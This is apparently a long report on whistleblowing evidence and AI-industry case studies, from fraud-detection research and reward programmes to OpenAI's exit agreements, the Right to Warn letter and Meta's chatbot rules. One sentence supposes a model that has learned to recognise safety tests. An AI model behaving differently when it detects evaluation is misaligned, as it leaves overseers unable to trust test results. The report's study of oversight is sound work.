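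Anonymity was much more common in a collection of AI and technology cases. AIWI chose 22 cases from more than 70, and the insiders stayed anonymous in 16 of the 22 (73%). AIWI gathered the anonymous cases from a single year of news reports and the six named ones from a much longer period. The 73% therefore reflects its choices as much as employees' behaviour, and doesn't necessarily mean AI staff are more cautious than other whistleblowers. In all six named cases, the employee tried internal channels first and the company later changed something, but AIWI would have been less likely to include a case that had no effect.

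### How corporate frauds come to light

Some researchers avoid part of this problem by starting from the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. The 2007 version of the paper credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud, such as auditors, found only 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

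Employees were the largest single group, but most of those who knew something evidently kept quiet. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a financial consultancy, notes that the study covered 230 of the largest frauds of the period, so several people at each company must have known at least part of what was happening. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed substantially as a result of speaking up. This is higher than Beri and Baker's rate of retaliation, but it relies on the employees' own allegations and again leaves out those who stayed anonymous.

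These figures also leave out frauds that nobody discovered. The same three economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. If employees expose 19% of the frauds that come to light, they expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This estimate is crude because it combines two studies, but it suggests that employees could expose many more frauds if more of them spoke.

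A high number of internal reports is a fairly good sign about a company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX, whose reporting tool Anthropic also uses. Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the system, a sizeable difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

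One explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. But well-run companies may simply have both more trusting staff and fewer problems. Hotlines like these mostly receive complaints about workplace conduct, so the results may not apply to a dispute over whether a model is safe to release. AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so its figure warrants some caution.

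Most people who report to a regulator seem to have told their employer first. Among whistleblowers who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 75% had done so, according to its 2021 report to Congress, compared with half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. The difference may be because a fifth of Beri and Baker's cases come from intelligence, where several people leaked directly to the press.

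Going to the authorities can also take years. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower who is also in Beri and Baker's sample. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint. Another three years passed before he gave a deposition, and he died by suicide while it was under way. One case can't show how long complaints usually take, but it illustrates why the proposed federal AI bill would let employees go to court after 180 days.

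### What cash rewards change

Employees expose more fraud when they can share in the money recovered. In Dyck and colleagues' study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue over fraud against government programmes, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, for example because a false bill is easy to document. Still, Dyck and colleagues found that the rewards increased detection without producing more frivolous suits. Reputation gave most people little incentive to expose fraud, with journalists the main exception.

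Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), studied the law behind those suits, the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the American government and keep part of the money recovered. Using records of employees' allegations, they compared cases with stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives were associated with more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted opportunists.

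The SEC's reward programme gives an idea of how much work it takes to handle reports. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and according to Beri and Baker it recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give an exact success rate, but it is clearly very low.

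Critics say that the office has only 30 to 50 employees to sift these tips, or 500 to 830 each per year. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm so long as they fail. They say that punishing innocent companies would undermine the law, because a company that expects a fine either way has less reason to obey it. I would add that false tips take up the time of the few people who can recognise a true one.

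### Experiments on what makes people report

Economists can't easily separate the effect of money from that of conscience or fear in field data, so they have studied reporting in laboratory experiments. Participants typically play employees who discover that a manager is breaking a rule, and they earn real money based on their choices. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, who found that rewards make people more likely to report. Experiments conflict on whether money also weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

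In one experiment on public approval, a manager's fraud benefited the firm at the expense of other participants, who represented the public. Rewards increased reporting and did not substantially weaken people's concern about what others would think of them. The prospect of being judged by the public made employees more likely to report the fraud when the public could see the harm it did, but less likely when the harm was less visible.

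If that holds outside the laboratory, an employee who reports that a model has learned to recognise safety tests may get less sympathy than one who reports a visible injury to a child. The employee may even have to explain to friends and family why the problem matters.

Protecting whistleblowers has had more mixed results. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider had participants act as employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees only had to believe their accusation to be protected, they made more reports, both true and false. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. A stricter rule, which based protection on the facts, reduced these problems.

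Most of the laws that might protect AI staff are closer to the lenient version, because they require only a reasonable belief. But employees in the experiment could protect themselves from dismissal by making a false accusation, and a real employee who falsely accused OpenAI or Anthropic would risk far more than a participant's fee. The experiment is therefore better evidence that investigators lose patience than of how many AI employees would lie.

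### Whether people believe a speaker who has something to lose

In theory, a warning should be more credible if the speaker would lose by giving it, and psychologists have found that audiences reason roughly this way. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave students statements about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor or more so when he argued for stronger courts.

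Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found a similar effect with speeches about the environment. Readers thought a speaker more sincere, and changed their opinions more, when the speaker's background or audience had led them to expect the opposite message. More recently, Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* tested corrections of the false claim that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, whose party stood to gain from the rumour, worked better than corrections from other sources.

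No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI insiders. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by showing several thousand people the same warning and randomly varying whether it came from a current employee with shares at stake, a former employee now at a rival, an executive or a university scientist. The older results may not apply in full, for two reasons. Readers would need to recognise that the speaker is giving something up, and few people know how AI companies use equity. Readers who regard alarming claims as advertising may also think that a dire forecast serves the speaker's interest.

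### What AI staff say about reporting

Surveys of AI employees consistently find fear and ignorance of the available channels, but nearly all of them omit the details needed to judge how common these are. For example, Wilson and colleagues' summary of AIWI's anonymous survey gives no sample size and doesn't explain how respondents were recruited. One respondent thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another didn't know of any way to report to the government and believed doing so would have broken a confidentiality agreement. That belief may well have been wrong, at least for reports to the SEC about a possible securities violation.

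The most striking figure comes from the weakest source, a Movchan Agency survey reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and more than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. These reasons are plausible, but the article doesn't state how many people answered or how the agency found them. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% could include a worker who once didn't challenge a colleague's inflated sales figure. "AI workers" may also include many people who have never worked at a frontier company.

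Interviews are better at explaining why employees stay silent than at measuring how many do. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions. Many had safeguards in mind but felt unable to introduce them. They described deadlines, box-ticking compliance, rewards for speed and negative professional consequences for raising concerns. The university doesn't give the number of interviews and plans a larger survey to test the findings. If these engineers are typical, many people who stay silent have ethical concerns, which Beri and Baker's sample can't show.

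Concern inside the leading companies dates back to at least March 2024, when Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a report commissioned by the American government that described significant worries among their workers. A co-author of the report said the level of concern was difficult to overstate. But a worried employee may still trust the company's hotline, so a survey of reporting channels would need to measure that trust separately.

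A better survey may come from AIWI and Coventry University, which have invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about concerns, barriers and disclosure channels. Coventry's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI promises a report. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The organisers try to exclude impostors by recruiting through particular routes, asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looking for inconsistent responses.

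The survey invitation promises that no metadata will be collected but also describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion" to detect impostors, and a cautious employee may notice the contradiction. Employees who distrust their company are probably the most eager to answer a whistleblowing charity's survey, unless they are too frightened to answer. Companies could reach a more representative group by surveying their own staff, but staff might not trust the anonymity. Outside researchers may also face legal threats, like the cease-and-desist letter to AIWI that Transformer reported.

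### How far the fraud evidence applies to AI

The evidence on rewards is the hardest to apply to AI. American programmes pay a percentage of a fine or of recovered money, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees involve no illegal conduct, so there would be no money to share. Even when an AI company does break the law, a reward may be too small to make up for what an employee could lose. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million, and the law offers no reward. If it paid 30%, the SEC's maximum, an employee would get $300,000 from the largest fine. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in equity at stake when he left OpenAI, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

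Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage than the SEC does if fines are not high enough, because whistleblowers may be giving up lucrative careers. But they also want the reward to stay below the fine, since otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation together and split the profit. If fines were limited to $1 million, a reward smaller than the fine would not have covered Kokotajlo's potential loss. Much larger fines would solve the problem for illegal conduct. For dangers that break no law, a government could pay a fixed sum for information that leads a company to correct a serious fault, though officials would need to decide what counts as serious.

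That decision is harder for AI than for fraud. An accountant can compare an invoice with a bank record and show that a payment was false. Whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen depends on how someone tests it, and two careful specialists may disagree. An AI office would therefore have more trouble telling good tips from bad ones, and false reports like those in the laboratory experiment on protection would be a more serious problem for it.

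Evidence about internal channels may apply somewhat better to AI, because a company can investigate a danger whether or not it is illegal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that their policies covered safety concerns even when nobody had broken a specific policy. But Stubben and Welch measured success by fines and lawsuits, and a company that ignores a legal but dangerous practice may face neither until harm occurs. Researchers would need another measure, such as how often reports led to a delayed release or a new safeguard.

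Specialists outside the companies are fairly optimistic about whistleblower protections. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and disruption of critical services. Depending on the risk, 66–75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective. They were asked to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, conditions that AI whistleblowers often lack. Only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry.

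The findings from other industries about fear of retaliation and of colleagues' disapproval probably apply most directly to AI, because employees can have these fears even when no law has been broken. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences of speaking out to be serious in AI because the industry is small and close-knit, and an employee who loses one job may find that people at the next company have heard why.

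A close-knit industry could also make it easier for employees to find others who share their concern. After the death of Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower, ten more employees came forward publicly. Press attention may have prompted some of the ten to speak, so this is weak evidence that one disclosure leads to another. Wilson and colleagues write that the Boeing whistleblowers had each seen hazards without knowing about the others, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them one at a time. Joint warnings give each employee some protection that a reward can't, and they don't need to be funded by a fine.

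## Case reports, 2018 to 2025: from Google's military contract to the Right to Warn letter

Most of the evidence on what happens when employees speak publicly about AI comes from accounts of single cases. A case report can establish the order of events, reproduce documents and record the reasons people gave at the time, but it can't show what would have happened if the employee had kept quiet. A company that drops a policy a week after a leak may have been about to drop it anyway, and a senator who quotes a whistleblower may already have drafted a bill.

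Some details make a causal claim more believable. A disclosure probably helped prompt officials' questions if they cite it in their letters. If a company was still enforcing a rule shortly before the story appeared, it probably wasn't about to abandon that rule anyway.

Each case raises five questions: what the person disclosed, whether anyone had tried internal channels first, who spoke and how, what they lost by speaking, and what officials or the public then did. The main cases from 2018 to 2025 all became famous, so, like Beri and Baker's sample, they are biased toward success.

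### Google staff and Project Maven

In 2017, the US Defense Department started Project Maven to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage automatically, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google won part of the work. Employees who found out objected internally, and the press reported the story in March 2018. A month later, the *New York Times* published a letter signed by about 3,100 employees to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare.

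More than 4,000 people eventually signed, about 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and around a dozen resigned. There is no sign that Google dismissed anyone for signing. It would have struggled to punish thousands of engineers that its rivals were eager to hire.

In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, though it would still work with the military in other areas. That October, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

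Pressure from staff is by far the most likely cause of Google's decision on Maven. The company gave way within two months of the letter's publication, though no law or court required it to. The public played only a small part. People outside Google learned about the contract and debated it, but the employees had the bargaining power. The Defense Department continued Project Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

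In February 2025, less than seven years after making them, Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Google didn't need anyone's permission because no contract or regulator enforced the promises it had made to its staff and the public.

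### Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper's topics included the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. She also criticised Google's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru announced on Twitter that it had fired her.

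More than 2,600 Google employees and thousands of outsiders signed a protest. Several members of Congress sent Pichai questions about the affair, and he apologised that it had made some staff doubt their place at the company. Google later changed how it reviewed research, but no law followed. The paper appeared in March 2021, and the dispute almost certainly brought it many more readers.

The Future of Life Institute notes that Google has often presented high-profile dismissals of objectors as disputes about security or academic standards. Some may have been, but outsiders can rarely tell because the company usually holds the evidence about an employee's conduct.

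In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, was sentient. He took his evidence to managers, who rejected it. He then spoke to the *Washington Post* under his own name and published transcripts of his conversations with the chatbot. Google put him on leave, then dismissed him that July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Google said its specialists had reviewed the claim and found that the evidence did not support it. Most outside experts agreed. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing, including fiction about conscious machines, can produce moving statements about its inner life when someone asks the right questions, whether or not it has one.

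Lemoine tried internal channels, gave his name and lost his job, so anyone who judged warnings only by the speaker's sacrifice would have rated his highly. But other people could read the transcripts and see how little they proved, which also seems to be why the false alarm did limited harm. A claim based on secret test results would have taken much longer to examine.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook's ranking system

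Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election misinformation at Facebook, left in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Many concerned the system that ranks posts in users' feeds. In 2018, Facebook had changed the ranking formula to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". An early version gave a post one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment, before adjusting for how well the users knew each other. Before that adjustment, ten long, angry comments earned a post more points than 200 likes did.

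Facebook's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and political parties in Europe told the company that the change was pushing them toward more negative posts. Managers had heard these concerns through internal channels, and Haugen gave people outside the company proof of that.

Haugen gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and filed complaints with the SEC, which protected her better than talking to the press alone. The newspaper began publishing its articles in September 2021. She revealed her identity on television in early October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. She had already left her job and had help from a legal charity, and Facebook does not appear to have sued her. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected her central accusation that the company put profit before safety.

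Two weeks after the first articles, some of which covered Instagram's effects on teenage girls, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate hearing, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

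The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from their ranking systems and give approved researchers access to data. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Haugen testified in both places and may have helped to strengthen or speed up these laws. But she can't have started them, because the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, months before anyone outside Facebook had seen her documents.

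American state attorneys general are more likely to have acted on the disclosure. They announced a joint investigation into Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, about two months after the first articles, and more than 40 states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023. Existing consumer protection law already gave them the power to demand evidence and sue, so they didn't need new legislation.

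### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's 2024 dispute with its former staff is unusually well documented. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the company in 2022 to work on governance, which included forecasting AI progress. According to a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald republished, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more effort guarding against risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and told his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

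When he left the company, he refused to sign its standard papers. He estimated that his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May that those papers required departing employees to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

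Former employees then gave Vox, the site that had published Piper's article, hundreds of pages of documents, which showed how OpenAI applied the pressure:

1. **A short deadline.** In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. When an employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days.
2. **A threat to the shares.** A separation letter stated that people had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Most gave in at this stage.
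3. **A threat to block sales.** When one former employee hired a lawyer instead of signing, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the sales that a private company arranges for its shareholders.

The last threat was clever because shares the holder can't sell are worth little in practice, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken away anyone's equity.

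On 18 May, the day after the first article, Altman said exactly that, apologised, and wrote that he hadn't known about the provision. Four days later, Vox reported that the legal documents giving OpenAI these powers bore his signature, dated April 2023. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign a long document without taking in every clause. Still, it shows why reporters needed the documents as well as the company's account of them.

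OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. In an internal memo seen by CNBC (2024), it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released people from existing promises, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Gizmodo described this as releasing most past employees.

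Publicity very probably caused OpenAI to drop the clause, or at least to drop it sooner. The company might have done so without the press. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox's documents include an email from that same spring in which a representative refused an employee more time to sign, and a company that had decided to abandon the policy would have had no reason to refuse.

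Kokotajlo was free to speak because he refused to sign, and anonymous sources supplied documents proving that the practice extended far beyond his case. OpenAI's promise let him keep the shares he had been ready to give up, though he could not have counted on that in April.

The change also spread beyond OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements in July 2024. As a result, more former employees could speak publicly, though the public gained no new right to hear from them.

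### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the retreat, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking for broader freedom to speak. Thirteen people signed, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

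Six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Kokotajlo said the OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited OpenAI for changing its policy but said it could still fire people and sue them for damages (Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

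The signatories made four demands of the companies. The table compares these demands with OpenAI's published position as of January 2026, when it issued its longer policy on raising concerns.

| Demand | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Mostly met in May 2024, except for mutual agreements |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: staff have an anonymous hotline and may go to regulators, but Compliance reviews which concerns go on to the board's committee |
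| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected | Not met: the policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met outside cases that the law already protects |

The signatories accepted a limit on the last demand. They wrote that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This limit is close to the European rules on going public and partly addresses the companies' complaint that the letter would let anyone publish anything. The signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate.

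OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. But the signatories mainly wanted employees to be free to speak to people the company didn't control, not just to the company itself.

The letter revealed almost nothing about particular models, but Kokotajlo was more specific in the *New York Times* article. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said that in 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that some of them had used an early version of GPT-4, which supported Kokotajlo's second-hand account on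 that point.

Other accounts from that year are harder to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in the spring, said he had got into trouble after sending the board a memo about weak security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and nobody has published documents that settle the matter.

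Many worried employees simply left. Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained at OpenAI. He told Fortune (2024) that those who left had not coordinated and were "sort of individually giving up". Their departures were much closer to Hirschman's silent exit than to a protest. Outsiders know why some of them left, but a staff list would have shown only that the team had shrunk.

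### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' questions

While the signatories were appealing to the companies, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 July 2024, their representatives wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, urging an investigation. They argued that the agreements broke Rule 21F-17 by discouraging contact with the commission. This let the whistleblowers challenge OpenAI's secrecy under a law written to protect investors, without having to show that its technology was dangerous.

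Whistleblowers gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley in a legally protected disclosure, and the *Washington Post* published it in mid-July. The newspaper had just reported employees' claims that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI told The Washington Post (2024) that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

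Senators from both parties then took up the employees' complaints. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a letter with 12 questions (US Senate, 2024). Their first footnote cited the reports on the exit agreements, the open letter, the SEC complaint and the GPT-4o tests, which leaves little doubt that these prompted the letter. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would stop using share sales to penalise employees who criticised it publicly.

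Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for the new agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced, and how many employees had asked the company's permission to give information to federal authorities since the start of 2023. The last question was shrewd, because such requests would suggest that the company had led its staff to think they needed permission. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman. They quoted the open letter as saying that its signatories had lost confidence in OpenAI, but those words come from Kokotajlo's resignation. The error presented the thirteen signatories' request for the right to speak as a much harsher judgment of the company.

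OpenAI answered Schatz's group on 31 July. Kwon repeated that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, and promised that it would still devote 20% of its computing power to safety research over several years (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024)). OpenAI had first made that promise for a team it disbanded in May. The company did not answer the senators' question about share sales, and instead repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

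Altman added that OpenAI was working with the government's AI Safety Institute to give it early access to the next major model. The senators had asked for something similar nine days earlier. But talks on an agreement must have begun before their letter arrived, and it is unclear how much the employees contributed. Grassley's staff had requested records twice in July, and OpenAI had still not supplied them when he wrote.

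In September 2024, William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Grassley later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The SEC has announced no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements, though it may investigate without telling the public. It still enforces the rule, and in May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting to the SEC, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

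### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

Some of the same people soon had a chance to influence a decision about who would control OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a commercial arm that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024, it announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, while the non-profit would fund charitable work in areas such as health and education.

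State attorneys general supervise charities, so two elected officials had power over OpenAI's plan. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the non-profit's beneficiaries because OpenAI is incorporated there, and her office pointed out that those beneficiaries are everyone.

On 11 April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear them in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They included Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had all signed the Right to Warn letter. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the letter's signatories, also represented the group.

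One of the 12, Todor Markov, also filed a declaration. He accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements, and called the OpenAI Charter, the company's published principles, a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealistic people. OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusations about Altman, but said that the non-profit would remain and that some of the former employees now worked for Anthropic, which had the same structure OpenAI wanted.

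Markov worked for Anthropic, so readers had reason to consider his motives. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. A grudge or loyalty to his new employer could still have influenced him.

Twelve days after the filing, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to intervene (Goldman, 2025). On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The attorneys general negotiated until late October, when both agreed not to oppose a revised plan. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the letters, compares the result with the original plan.

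| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Directors could at best balance the mission against profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
| The non-profit's power | That of a minority shareholder | It alone appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the company | Regular meetings, and notice of major changes in control |
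| Independent directors | No requirement | A majority |
| Control of AGI once developed | No special role for the non-profit | No special role for the non-profit |
| The non-profit's stake | Reportedly about 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |

The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI is more binding than Google's pledge on weapons. A San Francisco court can settle disputes about it, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's written consent. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to changes such as a new mission or a change of control. The office can hire experts to review these changes at the non-profit's expense. OpenAI must also publish a progress report at least once a year.

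It is hard to say how much of this the former employees achieved. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the court filing, in response to news of OpenAI's plans (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. A group of charities, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned him two days before the employees went to court. OpenAI dismissed the petition as full of serious misconceptions but answered it at length in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure.

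Unlike the others, the former employees could testify first-hand about what OpenAI had told its staff. Markov's declaration dealt largely with the Charter, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the new company's adoption of the Charter one of the key concessions. This is consistent with insiders having influenced the terms but doesn't prove it, because anyone could read the Charter and other campaigners had also stressed it.

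Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the letters, saw two "silver linings": the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the committee's power to stop a release (Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). Not For Private Gain called the outcome substantially better than the first plan but clearly worse than the non-profit's earlier control of the whole business.

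Another critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar worries among experts and advocates. The boards of the non-profit and the business initially had the same members, with one exception, so most of the non-profit's directors would be supervising themselves. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds majority. The full description of the safety committee's powers is in a September 2024 document that the public can't read.

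The former employees helped two elected attorneys general gain closer access to OpenAI's decisions, and the two now receive information that voters do not. This counts as more public involvement only if the attorneys general use their powers. They can in principle go to court if the safety committee approves a dangerous release for commercial reasons, but they will probably need an insider to tell them that this has happened.

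### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

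Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples involving children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Meta therefore made the first correction before the public knew about the problem, because it knew the public would soon find out.

Two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, called for an investigation on the day the story appeared. Hawley opened one the next day and gave Meta until 19 September to hand over drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or have romantic conversations with them. In September, the Federal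 Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions.

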